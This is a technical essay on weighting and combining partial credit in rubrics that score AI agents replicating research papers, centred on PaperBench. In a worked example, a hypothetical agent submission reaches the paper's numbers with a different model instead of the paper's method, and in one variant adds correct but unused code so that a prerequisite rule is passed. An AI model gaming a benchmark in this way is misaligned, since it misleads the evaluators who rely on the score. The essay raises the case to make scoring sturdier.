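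Researchers still use Code-Dev as a main benchmark. *ReproAgent* (2026) uses the average Code-Dev score over the 20 papers as its primary measure of a system that generates code repositories. *Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction Enabled by Fine-Grained Verification* also reports the unweighted share of code leaves passed, and reports that its system met 30 more requirements per paper on average than PaperCoder, an earlier system. Such comparisons can reasonably show which system writes more of the code a paper calls for, as long as the same judge grades both. Checking whether the code for those 30 extra requirements works would require running it.

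## Setting weights and computing the score

After the judge marks every leaf 1 or 0, the rest of the scoring is arithmetic. It uses weights that people set by judgment, and their choices can determine which of two submissions scores higher.

### The formula

Every requirement in a PaperBench rubric has a weight, a number that gives its importance relative to its siblings, the other requirements under the same parent. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

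parent's score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each s is the score of one child, from 0 to 1, and each w is that child's weight. The scorer repeats the calculation at every level, working up the tree to the Replication Score at the top.

A second method gives the same total in one step. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights in its sibling group, so that every group adds up to 1. Then multiply these normalised weights along the path from the top of the tree to a leaf. The product is the leaf's effective weight, e, and with m for the judge's mark of 1 or 0:

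Replication Score = e₁m₁ + e₂m₂ + … (over all leaves)

The methods agree because the shares of the score assigned to each requirement's children add up to that requirement's own share. The effective weights of all the leaves therefore add up to 1, and a submission's score is the sum of the effective weights of the leaves it passes.

How much a branch counts toward the score depends on its siblings' weights as well as its own. In the published excerpt from the FRE rubric, the branch for implementing the methods has a weight of 3. It would count for 75% of the score if its siblings' weights added up to 1, and 30% if they added up to 7.

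### Six leaves and three submissions

A rubric might have two branches. Branch A covers a paper's main comparison and has a weight of 3. Branch B has a weight of 1 and covers an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Each branch has a code leaf, an execution leaf and a result leaf.

| Leaf | Weight | Calculation | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
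| A, code | 2 | 3/4 × 2/4 | 0.375 |
| A, execution | 1 | 3/4 × 1/4 | 0.1875 |
| A, result | 1 | 3/4 × 1/4 | 0.1875 |
| B, code | 1 | 1/4 × 1/4 | 0.0625 |
| B, execution | 1 | 1/4 × 1/4 | 0.0625 |
| B, result | 2 | 1/4 × 2/4 | 0.125 |

The first submission contains correct code for both experiments, but nothing runs. It passes the two code leaves and scores 0.375 + 0.0625, or 43.75%. The second completes the main comparison but never starts the ablation, so it earns all of branch A and scores 75%. The third contains and runs code for both experiments, but neither result matches the paper. It loses only the two result leaves and scores 68.75%.

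The second submission reproduced the paper's main finding, while the third did more of the work and reproduced no finding at all. The second comes out ahead only because the rubric's writer gave the main comparison a weight of 3:

| Submission | A weighs 3 | A weighs 2 | A weighs 1 | Six leaves counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All code, nothing runs | 43.75% | 41.7% | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| A complete, B untouched | 75% | 66.7% | 50% | 50% |
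| All coded and run, no result matches | 68.75% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 66.7% |

The last two submissions tie with a weight of 2 and swap places with a weight of 1. All three weights are defensible for a main comparison and its ablation.

### Splitting a leaf

Counting every leaf equally would avoid arguments about weights, but the score would then depend on how finely the writer divided each requirement. Suppose the writer replaces branch B's execution leaf with five leaves, one for each of the ablation's five settings. Running the ablation now makes up half of a ten-leaf rubric. With no change to either submission, the one that completed branch A drops from 50% to 30%, and the one that ran everything without matching a result rises from 67% to 80%.

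In a tree, the writer can prevent this by keeping the old execution requirement as a parent with a weight of 1 and putting the five new leaves under it. Each leaf then has an effective weight of 0.0125, a fifth of the original 0.0625, and all three submissions keep their scores. A score changes only if a submission ran some but not all of the settings. For example, running three of the five now earns 3.75 points instead of zero.

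The protection is weaker if the writer puts the five leaves directly under B, each with a weight of 1. Branch B still counts for 25% of the total, but running the ablation now counts for five-eighths of the branch instead of a quarter. The score of the submission that ran everything rises from 68.75% to 75%, the same as that of the submission that reproduced the main comparison.

In the PINN paper's tree, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves concern execution, so weighting all leaves equally would give execution 92% of the score and code 6%. The published scores suggest that the tree gives code far more than 6%. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 5.7% on this paper, even though it averaged 0.1% on execution leaves across the whole benchmark. With equal weights, it would have needed to pass around half of the paper's code leaves or more to score 5.7%, which is unlikely given its 7.7% average on code elsewhere.

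### Shallow leaves and deep branches

A minor requirement near the top of a tree can get a large share of the score. Suppose the writer of the toy rubric adds a top-level leaf for downloading the dataset and gives it a weight of 2, because nothing else can work without the data. The top-level weights now add up to 6, so this leaf carries 33% of the score. The whole ablation branch carries 17%, and the paper's two results together carry 21%. Few authors would agree that downloading a dataset is worth more than all of their results, but the writer only had to compare the new leaf with the branches next to it.

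In the FRE rubric, a compound leaf that requires both an encoder-decoder network and a policy has a weight of 1. The leaf about sorting rewards into 32 bins, two levels further down, also has a weight of 1. If every sibling group involved had four members of equal weight, the compound leaf would count 16 times as much as the 32-bin leaf. That may well be reasonable, since the network matters more than one detail of its input, but the ratio does not appear in the rubric.

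Rubric writers can catch such accidents by sorting all the leaves by effective weight and asking the paper's author about those at the top. Comparing a few pairs of leaves from different branches also helps, because the normal procedure never requires it.

### Importance and difficulty

PaperBench weights each requirement by its importance to the paper, regardless of difficulty, so a requirement that takes days of computing can carry less weight than one that takes ten minutes. Starace and colleagues chose this to reward replicators for prioritizing the more important parts.

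Difficulty would be an unstable basis for weights because it depends on the replicator's experience and equipment. A step that o1 could not complete in 2025 may be routine for an agent in late 2026. Weights based on difficulty would need regular revision, and each revision would make new scores incomparable with old ones. They would also give a lot of credit for work that has little to do with the paper's claims, such as finding an old version of a software package.

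The drawback of weighting by importance is that the score doesn't measure how much of the work is done. An agent that scores 40% may still have far more than 60% of the work left. When Starace and colleagues gave o1 36 hours instead of 12, its average score rose only from 24.4% to 26.0%, and most of its progress in the 36-hour run came in the first hour.

It is also hard to weight code leaves by importance. Readers of a paper care about its results, and the code matters mainly because it produces them. By that standard, a result leaf should outweigh the code leaf it depends on, as it does in branch B of the toy rubric. But weighting the whole rubric this way would push weak agents' scores back towards zero, which partial credit is meant to avoid. Branch A gives code twice the weight of the result, which makes more sense for tracking progress than for reflecting importance, and a single weight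 can't fully do both.

Decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options when goals conflict, defines importance more exactly. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, a doctoral thesis (Pöyhönen, 1998), explains that a weight measures how much it matters to move from the worst level of something to the best, so salary has no weight apart from a specific difference in pay. A job-seeker may call salary the most important goal and still turn down a job that pays slightly more but is otherwise worse, because the difference in pay is so small.

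A leaf's weight should reflect the difference between failing and passing it. Suppose one leaf accepts any accuracy better than guessing, and another requires an accuracy within 1 point of the paper's. Both test the main accuracy result, but passing the second achieves much more, so it should weigh more. People tend not to account fully for this difference. Von Nitzsch and Weber, in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), varied the range of possible outcomes and found that their subjects adjusted the weights by less than the theory requires.

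Asking an author "how important is this?" tends to prompt an answer about the leaf's topic. It is better to ask which of two failed leaves would bring a submission closer to a replication if only one could be fixed, and by how much.

### Who decides

Starace and colleagues relied on each paper's author to help set the weights. An author knows which experiment the argument depends on, but may overrate the new method and underrate the methods it was compared with. Since only one author worked on each rubric, we can't tell how much the weights would change with a different author.

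A language model can also set the weights. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of long programming sessions, a model receives a task and writes a rubric for scoring unfinished versions of the code. Its instructions recommend 10 to 14 pass-or-fail items for most tasks, with whole-number weights that add up to 100. The model should give more weight to behaviour that is central for the user and none to plans, explanations and status updates.

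This rubric has no branches, so each number is already an effective weight. An item with a weight of 12 is worth 12% of the score, and readers can judge whether that seems right. Dividing 100 points this way would be hard for a PaperBench rubric, which has 416 leaves on average. Each leaf would get about a quarter of a point, and nobody can keep 416 items in mind while weighting them. Pöyhönen gives the same reason for weighting large problems one branch at a time.

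### How people choose weights

Psychologists and decision analysts have used value trees to study this kind of weighting since the 1980s. A value tree divides a general goal, such as a good energy policy, into more specific ones, and analysts multiply the weights down its branches as PaperBench does. The task in their experiments was very similar to weighting a replication rubric, although none of the experiments involved one.

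**Splitting bias** is the tendency to give more weight to the more detailed parts of a tree. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight trees that divided the same three objectives into three, four, five or six attributes. The more detailed parts got significantly higher weights under several weighting techniques. The bias was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out an attribute makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

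A writer who weights the methods branch after filling it with 300 leaves may think it more important than when it was a single line, and so give it a larger weight at the top of the tree. Normalising the weights corrects for the number of leaves in a branch but not for this bias. Setting the top-level weights before dividing the branches should reduce the risk.

Pöyhönen objects that the early studies averaged over large groups, and an average can show a bias that few individuals have. In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen looked at individuals and found that dividing an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. So a rubric writer can't assume that the most detailed branch always gets too much weight. The experiment still shows that weights change with the tree's layout, even though they should depend only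 on what matters to the person.

They attribute much of this to how people use numbers. People often know which of two things matters more but not how many times more, so the numbers they pick mostly express the order. In an example from Pöyhönen, someone who starts by giving the least important of four attributes 10 points might rate the four at 10, 20, 40 and 70. The same person, told to start by giving the most important one 100, might rate them at 70, 80, 90 and 100. The order is the same, but after normalisation the top attribute's weight is 50% in the first case and 29% in the second, while the bottom one's is 7% and 21%. A rubric writer who thinks of weights as 1, 2 and 3 will produce different scores from one who thinks in marks out of ten, even if they agree about the paper.

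Weighting by branch also gives different weights from weighting everything at once. In *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models* (Stillwell, von Winterfeldt and John, 1987), 37 non-experts weighted the considerations in a choice between nuclear power, coal, and a mix of geothermal energy and conservation. Weighting through the tree gave higher ratios between the weights than weighting all the considerations together. One reason to expect this is that weights are multiplied down the tree. In the toy rubric, the code for the main comparison counts six times as much as the code for the ablation, although the writer never used a number above 3.

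Within a single group of siblings, the error may be in the opposite direction. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* presents a model in which people start by dividing the weight equally within each group and then adjust it too little. The weights that employees of an electric utility gave to environmental and economic attributes fit this model. If rubric writers do the same, many weights will stay at or near 1, and the number of siblings will largely determine what a leaf is worth. If every weight in the toy rubric were left at 1, completing the main comparison would earn 50% instead of 75%.

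The evidence for these biases comes from experiments, many with students who had no stake in the outcome. Authors weighting their own papers over several rounds of review might do better. Pöyhönen also found, in a small and preliminary experiment, that people who understood the method better showed less bias, which is another reason to show authors the effective weights and let them revise.

### Trees against flat lists

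Listing every leaf with its effective weight turns any tree into a flat list that gives the same scores. The shape of a rubric can therefore affect the total only by influencing choices such as which leaves people write, what weights they assign and how the judge reads each leaf.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested these effects separately in *From Structure to Validity*, using 1,500 questions, half from *RubricBench* and half from HealthBench, a set of medical questions with criteria written by physicians. Trees worked better than flat lists for writing criteria. A language model covered 57.4% of the experts' criteria according to one judge model and 43.9% according to another when it built a rubric branch by branch, compared with 52.2% and 42.1% when it wrote a flat list.

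Part of that gain came from the many extra model calls used to build a tree. When the researchers ran the flat method the same number of times and averaged the results, its coverage was 56.8% with one judge and 41.1% with the other, 0.6 and 2.8 points below the tree's.

Qian and colleagues found no advantage in using the tree to compute the score. They kept the leaves and the judge's marks fixed, changed only how they combined the marks, and checked how often the totals picked the answer that people had preferred from a pair. Flat weighting was right 73.2% of the time with the first judge and 73.0% with the second, compared with 72.6% and 71.3% for tree weighting. A more elaborate weighting scheme made little difference to either. In their own system, they build a tree to find the criteria and then weight the leaves directly.

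Weights could still matter for replication despite these small differences. The test depended only on which of two chat answers scored higher, and many different sets of weights will put the same answer first. PaperBench reports a percentage, which can change a lot even when the order stays the same. A chat rubric is also short enough for a model to weight every leaf sensibly in one pass. For a rubric with hundreds of leaves, the tree may still be the only practical way to set weights.

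The tree also helped the judge, provided that it still checked every leaf. Qian and colleagues edited good answers so that they failed chosen criteria, then asked the judge to identify exactly those criteria. Showing the judge the headings above each leaf improved its accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. Having it inspect only the branches that looked faulty lowered its accuracy by up to 7.5 points, because one wrong decision near the top made it miss every fault below. PaperBench's judge works much like the best arrangement, since it grades each leaf and sees the requirements above it.

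### Weight and influence

Even weights that perfectly express an author's views may not determine what separates one submission from another. This problem is familiar to people who build composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one ranking of countries or universities. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo and colleagues (2013) examined five such indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that a component's stated weight was often very different from its actual effect on the ranking. The components varied by different amounts and were correlated with one another, and often no choice of weights could have given them the importance the developers stated.

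A component that hardly varies has little effect on a ranking, even if its weight is large. Suppose half of all submissions pass the toy rubric's code leaf for the main comparison, and 2% pass the result leaf. The code leaf has twice the effective weight of the result leaf, but it contributes about seven times as much standard deviation to the scores (0.19 against 0.026). PaperBench had a similar problem in 2025, when agents almost never passed a result leaf. The rubric's weights on results lowered every agent's score but did very little to distinguish one agent from another.

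Once agents improve enough that nearly every submission has correct code, the code leaves will add the same amount to nearly every score, and the ranking will depend on execution and results. The same rubric and weights will then reward different skills than they did in 2025.

Correlation between leaves can have an even larger effect. If a missing package stops the toy rubric's reproduction script at the first line, the submission fails both execution leaves and both result leaves, losing 56.25 points for a fault that no leaf directly covers. The weights show how much meeting each requirement is worth, but not how many points a single mistake can lose.

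### How much of the score is code?

Starace and colleagues do not report how much of PaperBench's total weight rests on each type of leaf, but their results for o1 put limits on it. In the set-up that kept agents working until time ran out, o1 averaged 43.3% on code leaves, 4.5% on execution leaves and 0.0% on result leaves, and its overall score was 24.4%. If c, e and r are the three types' shares of the weight, then approximately:

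24.4 = 43.3c + 4.5e + 0.0r, with c + e + r = 1

If all the weight outside code were on results, code's share would be 24.4 ÷ 43.3, or 56%. If it were all on execution, the share would be (24.4 − 4.5) ÷ (43.3 − 4.5), or 51%. Any mixture would give a share between the two, so code probably carries 51% to 56% of the weight. I inferred this range from published averages, and the true share could lie outside it.

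One reason for caution is that the scores by type seem to come from two of o1's runs and the overall score from three. Depending on which run the scores by type leave out, the range could widen to about 49% to 59%. Another reason is that the equation treats averages over 20 papers as if they came from one large rubric, which could skew the result if o1 did unusually well or badly on the papers where code has the most weight.

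The score for a single type of leaf also depends on how the scorer calculates it. Suppose a submission to the toy rubric has only the code for the main comparison. If the scorer deletes all leaves of other types and recalculates the tree, branch A still outweighs branch B by 3 to 1, and the submission scores 75% on code. If the scorer keeps the original effective weights, the leaf for that code has 0.375 of the total code weight of 0.4375, and the submission scores 86%. Only the second method fits the equation exactly, and the paper doesn't specify which one produced the published figures. The same ambiguity applies to Code-Dev scores.

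Applying the same calculation to the other agents' results gives a rough check. Code's share is 57% to 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, 53% for GPT-4o, and 50% to 51% for o3-mini in the modified set-up. The figures for all agents range from 44% to 68%, but most are between 50% and 61%, close to the 53% found by counting code leaves within each paper and averaging over papers.

By these estimates, a submission with perfect code and no working run would score a little over 50%, higher than any agent's average in 2025. At least 90% of o1's 24.4% score came from code. The best human attempts on three papers scored 41.4% overall, averaging 72.4% on code, 20.4% on execution and 8.9% on results. By the same method, between 71% and 90% of that overall score came from code.

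## Choosing the rule that combines partial credit

PaperBench combines scores with a weighted mean, which is a **compensatory rule**, meaning that success on one requirement can make up for failure on another. A submission can therefore earn half the marks with code that never runs. The weights determine how much each success can make up for. In the toy rubric, the code leaf for the main comparison is worth as many points as that branch's execution and result leaves together. Different weights would change these amounts, but only a different rule can prevent compensation altogether.

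Before combining any marks, a scorer also has to decide how much credit a single leaf can earn.

### Credit within a leaf

PaperBench marks every leaf 1 or 0. Suppose a leaf requires a submission to compare the paper's method with three established ones, PPO, SAC and TD3. A submission that includes only PPO and SAC gets nothing for that leaf. If the rubric's writer had split it into three equally weighted leaves, one for each method, the same work would get two-thirds of the credit. Another option is to keep the single leaf and let the judge award part of the mark.

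*SA-Bench*, from August 2026, gives partial credit. It divides 30 machine-learning papers into 1,491 claims about how to implement them. A language model reads the submission's code without running it and scores each claim at one of five levels.

| Score | What the judge finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code implements the whole claim correctly | Every setting matches the paper |
| 0.75 | The core is right, with a minor deviation | The paper trains with an optimizer called Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, and the code uses 0.003 |
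| 0.5 | The main logic is there, but an important part is missing | The code includes PPO and SAC but not TD3 |
| 0.25 | A different approach replaces the core | The code replaces Adam with another optimizer, SGD, at a rate of 0.1 |
| 0 | Nothing is there, or the code contradicts the paper | The code includes none of the three rival methods |

A paper's score is the plain average of its claims' scores. Twelve agent configurations attempted all 30 papers and averaged 0.221. Going by the published breakdown, about 5% of claims earned full marks and about 18% earned 0.5 or more. Pass-or-fail marking would therefore have given the agents roughly 0.05 if a pass required full marks, or 0.18 if it required at least half credit.

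The breakdown also implies that about 44% of claims scored exactly 0.25, and that these scores account for nearly half of the average. On claims about experimental protocol, such as which datasets and rival methods to use, they account for about four-fifths. A submission that replaced the core of every claim with something else would score 0.25, which is more than the agents averaged. If the 0.25 scores were zeros, the average would fall to about 0.12. Graded credit can distinguish a nearly correct attempt from an empty file, but this scale gives a lot of credit to work that a strict replicator would call wrong.

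More levels also give judges more boundaries to disagree about. People checked 200 of the judge's marks against the evidence and agreed with about 87% of them. The disagreements were mostly about whether to give methods and formulas 0.25 or 0.5, where the judge has to decide whether the core mechanism is incomplete or missing. Such a disagreement changes the claim's score by only 0.25, compared with 1 for a disagreement over a pass-or-fail leaf.

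The missing TD3 comparison shows that the boundaries between scores are hard to draw. The benchmark's worked example scores this omission 0.5, but its general guide allows 0.75 when a submission omits one rival method that isn't central. The judge has to decide whether TD3 is central, which the paper may not state.

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) scored answers on three levels in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, which proposes publishing research as a package for AI agents, with claims, code, raw results and a record of failed attempts. To test the idea, they had agents answer questions about published work. A correct answer scored 1, one with the main insight but without important details scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. Numbers had to be exact for full credit. Three levels are easier to apply than five, but the middle one then covers everything from a minor error to a half-complete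 answer.

The study also had agents reproduce parts of 15 papers from PaperBench's public release. A judge marked 1,743 requirements as yes, partial or no, without knowing whether the agent had worked from the new package or from the ordinary paper and its code. The study weights easy, medium and hard tasks in the ratio 1:2:3, whereas PaperBench weights by importance. Agents with the package scored 64.4%, and those with the ordinary paper and code scored 57.4%.

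The weights made little difference to that comparison. The package's lead was 4.9 points on easy tasks, 5.6 on medium ones and 8.5 on hard ones, so counting all tasks equally would have given a lead of about 6.4 points instead of 7.0.

### Five rules, four submissions

With graded leaves, credit for one requirement can still make up for failing another. The toy rubric's three submissions, plus a fourth, can show how other combining rules treat this trade-off. The fourth submission runs the main comparison and gets the paper's numbers, but its code doesn't implement the paper's method. It might, for example, start from a stronger ready-made model and train it in the ordinary way until the accuracy happens to match. It passes the execution and result leaves for the main comparison, fails the code leaf and never attempts the ablation.

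These are the five rules:

- **Weighted mean:** add up the effective weights of the leaves that pass.
- **Prerequisites:** count an execution leaf only if the code leaf in its branch passes, and a result leaf only if both of the others pass.
- **Result required:** give a branch its ordinary score if its result leaf passes, and zero otherwise.
- **Full-reproduction threshold:** give 100% if the weighted mean is above 90%, the limit that PAPERBENCHX uses, and zero otherwise.
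- **Geometric mean:** multiply together the submission's scores on code, execution and result leaves, then take the cube root.

| Submission | Weighted mean | Prerequisites | Result required | Threshold | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All code, nothing runs | 43.75% | 43.75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A complete, B untouched | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0% | 72.8% |
| All coded and run, no result matches | 68.75% | 68.75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
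| A matched by another method | 37.5% | 0% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |

Prerequisites change only the fourth submission's score. They take away credit only when a later leaf passes and an earlier one fails, so an agent that writes good code and then gets stuck loses no credit. Of the four alternatives to the weighted mean, prerequisites keep the most partial credit.

Requiring a result in each branch has almost the opposite effect. The third submission gets zero because it missed the published numbers, perhaps through bad luck, even though it did all the work honestly. The fourth used the wrong method and keeps its 37.5%. The rule suits a reader who only wants to know which findings were reproduced, but it needs a separate check on how the submission obtained them.

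The threshold treats all four attempts as failures, which is correct if the aim is to count full reproductions. It doesn't remove compensation completely, because the total it tests is still a weighted mean. In the toy rubric, a submission could fail the ablation's code leaf, pass everything else and clear the threshold with 93.75%. In a rubric with hundreds of leaves, the paper's main result could easily have an effective weight below 10%. A submission could then fail to reproduce that result and still count as a full reproduction.

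The geometric mean is high only if a submission does reasonably well on all three types of leaf, and it is zero if the submission scores zero on any type. The second submission earns 0.857 of the weight on code leaves, 0.75 on execution leaves and 0.6 on result leaves. The product is 0.386, and its cube root gives a score of 0.728.

That makes the rule very sensitive to the first success. If the third submission also matched the ablation's result, its weighted mean would rise by 12.5 points, to 81.25%, but its geometric mean would jump from zero to 73.7%. A scorer could prevent the zero by setting a minimum for each type, but the score would then depend heavily on the minimum chosen. The third submission would get 21.5% with a minimum of 1% and 10% with a minimum of 0.1%.

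Taking the geometric mean across the three types of leaf would have lowered PaperBench's published scores a great deal. The best human attempts on three papers scored 41.4% overall, but based on their average score for each type, their geometric mean would have averaged at most about 24%. The geometric mean for o1, which averaged 0.0% on results, would have been zero or very close to zero.

The geometric mean also doesn't depend on whether the three types of success come from the same experiment. Suppose a submission contains correct code for the main comparison but never runs it, and matches the ablation's result with code that isn't the paper's. None of its results came from the right method, yet it scores 44% under the geometric mean. Under the prerequisite rule, it scores 37.5%, all for the code.

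### Which leaves depend on which

A scorer can apply prerequisites only if the rubric records them. In the toy rubric, the prerequisites are obvious because each branch has one leaf of each type. PaperBench's rubrics give the order of the requirements but don't record which ones depend on others.

The order of the leaves is not enough to determine which ones depend on others. If every leaf depended on all the leaves before it, the toy rubric's ablation would depend on the main comparison only because it comes second. A submission that completed only the ablation would then score zero instead of 25%, even if the two experiments were unrelated.

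Starace and colleagues suggest adding links between requirements, which would form a dependency graph with an arrow from each requirement to every requirement that needs it. A requirement could then have any number of links, instead of the single parent it has in a tree. For example, results in several branches could depend on the same leaf for loading a dataset, and each result could also depend on its own training code.

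Drawing the graph would be a lot of work, because a PaperBench rubric of average size has 86,320 pairs of leaves. Most pairs are obviously unrelated, but a missing link would give a submission unsupported credit, and a false link would take away credit it had earned. It would be less work to link each result leaf only to the code and execution leaves in its own branch, and have the paper's author add the few links that cross branches.

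*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) records dependencies between tasks, but the scoring rule it describes doesn't use them. The benchmark divides 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, and each task's metadata lists any earlier tasks it depends on. A task earns credit if all its numbers fall within the tolerances, regardless of the results of earlier tasks, and the main score is an average over papers.

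A language model drafted the tasks in the benchmark's extension, which also has a field for prerequisites. But the drafting prompt required every task to be completely independent of the others, so that field should be empty.

ReplicationBench is stricter within a task. One task in the extension asks for the positions of three peaks in the distribution of black-hole masses, each with a median and the two ends of an interval. A submission with eight of the nine numbers right gets no credit. This non-compensatory rule makes sense if the nine numbers come from one analysis, because an error in one casts doubt on the rest.

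Even a complete graph can't show whether a submission's later work really used its earlier work. Ye and colleagues describe an attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to replicate a paper on gas flowing out of galaxies. The agent first separated lines in the galaxies' light into a narrow and a broad component, and did it fairly well. The next task explicitly required it to use that separation, but the agent wrote new code that fitted a single component. In a later task, it mixed numbers from the two analyses.

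The same gap would let the toy rubric's fourth submission get around the prerequisite rule. It could include a correct implementation of the paper's method that is never run, and still get the matching numbers from the other model. The code leaf would pass because the correct code is there. To close the gap, the execution leaf must require that this code ran, and the result leaf must require that the numbers came from that run.

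### Softer prerequisites

The prerequisite rule also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly fails the code leaf of the submission that completed the main comparison, the submission's score drops from 75% to 37.5% under the weighted mean. Under the prerequisite rule, it drops to zero, because nothing after the code leaf can count. The first leaf in each chain is usually code, the type on which PaperBench's judge was least reliable.

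Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a compromise. They study rubrics that supply rewards for training language models, where a plain weighted sum can reward an answer for using evidence well even if the evidence is false. Their method builds a dependency graph for each rubric and reduces credit when a prerequisite fails, without always removing it:

adjusted mark = judge's mark × (q₁ + (1 − q₁)λ₁) × (q₂ + (1 − q₂)λ₂) × …

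Each prerequisite has its own bracket, where q is the prerequisite's adjusted mark, from 0 to 1, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails completely. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether a criterion applies. The rule becomes an ordinary weighted sum if every λ is 1, and the strict prerequisite rule if every λ is 0 and the judge gives only passes and fails.

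In the toy rubric, suppose the execution and result leaves each depend only on the code leaf. The fourth submission would then score 22.5% with weak links and 7.5% with strong ones, instead of 37.5% or zero. A submission would also keep some of its credit if the judge mistakenly failed its correct code leaf.

Lv and colleagues trained two small language models with each kind of reward and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks:

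| Average score after training | Plain weighted sum | Strict prerequisites | Softer prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Across six comparisons, each testing one model on one set of tasks, strict prerequisites always did worse than the plain sum and softer ones always did better. This is a reason to avoid strict rules when the judge is unreliable, but it is only indirect evidence about replication because the experiment measured how well models learned from the scores. A model can learn poorly from a reward that is often zero, even if every zero is correct. A benchmark score also has to be explainable to readers, and there is no obvious reason to use 0.2 rather than 0.3 for a strong link.

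### Gates

A prerequisite affects only the leaves that depend on it. A **gate** is a requirement that, if unmet, removes all or a large part of a submission's other credit. PaperBench's penalties for a missing reproduction script and for opening a forbidden site are both gates, although neither is in its formula. Both concern the conditions of the test, but some newer benchmarks also use gates for the scientific content.

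*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) tests whether agents can design experiments in simulated copies of real laboratories. Each of the 52 tasks has a rubric with full and partial credit. A few rubric items are core items, meaning that failing one would make the final report wrong. If any core item gets less than full credit, the whole run scores zero. When the judge gives a core item full credit, two more independent checks must confirm it.

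Requiring an item to pass all three checks greatly reduces undeserved passes, but it also rejects more good work. If each check wrongly accepts a bad item 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three will accept it only 0.1% of the time. If each check wrongly rejects a correct item 5% of the time, the item will fail at least one check 14% of the time, and a report with three correct core items will get a zero 37% of the time. Errors by the same judge are probably not independent, so both effects should be smaller in practice.

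You, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, apply a similar rule to whole research projects in physics. They divide the criteria for each project into blockers, which are essential to its scientific validity, and non-blockers, which concern its quality. A run has to pass every blocker and an automatic check of its numerical results. If it fails any of these, it scores zero. If it passes them all, its score depends only on the non-blockers:

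score = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (2 × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ))

Each s is 0 if the run misses the criterion, 1 if it partly meets it and 2 if it fully meets it, and each w is a weight from 1 to 10. If there are only two non-blockers, and the run partly meets one with weight 8 and fully meets one with weight 2, the score is 100 × (8 × 1 + 2 × 2) ÷ 20, or 60. Blockers also have weights, but the calculation doesn't use them.

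Gates, unlike weights, can represent a requirement that is necessary but worth very little by itself, such as using the right dataset. If a submission trains on the wrong data, none of its results are evidence about the paper, however careful the rest of the work is. In a weighted mean, the dataset leaf would need a huge weight to pull such a submission's score close to zero. But with a weight of 90%, a submission that only downloaded the right data would score 90%. A gate instead sets the score to zero if the requirement fails and adds nothing if it passes.

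The objection to gates is that they bring back the uninformative zeros that partial credit was meant to remove. In FrontierPhysics, each of 26 configurations made 168 runs, and none passed more than 46. Every configuration therefore scored zero on at least 122 runs (73%), and a report with one wrong number scored the same as an empty one. The benchmark's team and contributors had to go through GPT-6 Astra's 168 runs by hand to find out what had gone wrong. In PaperBench, a gate on each paper's main result would have reduced nearly every score to zero in 2025, because agents almost never passed the result leaves.

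This objection depends on how many attempts pass the gates. TwinLab-Bench's gates are strict, but its 13 models' average scores still range from 5.4 to 45.0, which is enough to tell them apart. An average over 52 tasks can be informative even if many individual scores are zero, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know how far one attempt at one paper got.

The number of gates matters as much as their difficulty. An agent with an independent 80% chance of clearing each gate has a 51% chance of clearing all three gates in one rubric and an 11% chance of clearing all ten in another. Marking every important leaf as a gate therefore makes scoring nearly pass-or-fail. It is safer to reserve gates for failures that make the other evidence worthless, such as invented numbers or the wrong dataset, and to give partial credit for hard but ordinary requirements.

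Gates also need testing on work that ought to pass. Wan and Zhu replayed an expert's solution to each of their tasks. The solutions averaged 97.8 out of 100, so correct work can pass their gates. Replication benchmarks rarely have a complete reference solution, but a few partial submissions that an expert considers sound would be enough for this test.

A benchmark can report both gates and partial credit by publishing the ordinary weighted score alongside which gates the submission passed. The fourth toy submission would then appear as "37.5%, wrong method", which is more informative than either 37.5% or zero. This requires no extra grading, because all five columns of the table come from the same six marks for each submission.

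The benchmark should choose its headline rule before any results are available, though. The developer of the third toy submission would have reason to prefer the weighted mean, which gives it 68.75%, to the geometric mean, which gives it 0%.

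## Checking whether the score overstates progress

Many readers will take a score of 40% to mean that the replicator got 40% of the way to reproducing the paper. A scorer can check whether that reading is too generous by splitting the total by leaf type and comparing it with the full-reproduction rate, neither of which needs extra grading. The split shows whether the credit came from code that a judge read or from results that agree with the paper. The full-reproduction rate shows how often an attempt met all, or nearly all, of the requirements. If the result score is far below the total and full reproductions are rare, most of the credit is for preparatory work.

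### The best human attempts

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one to attempt four of PaperBench's papers. Each paper had three independent attempts by participants who felt confident about replicating it. They worked part-time over four weeks with one GPU each, and they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, the team graded the attempts and continued only the best one for each paper. One of these ended after 24 hours, so the published 48-hour average covers the other three papers.

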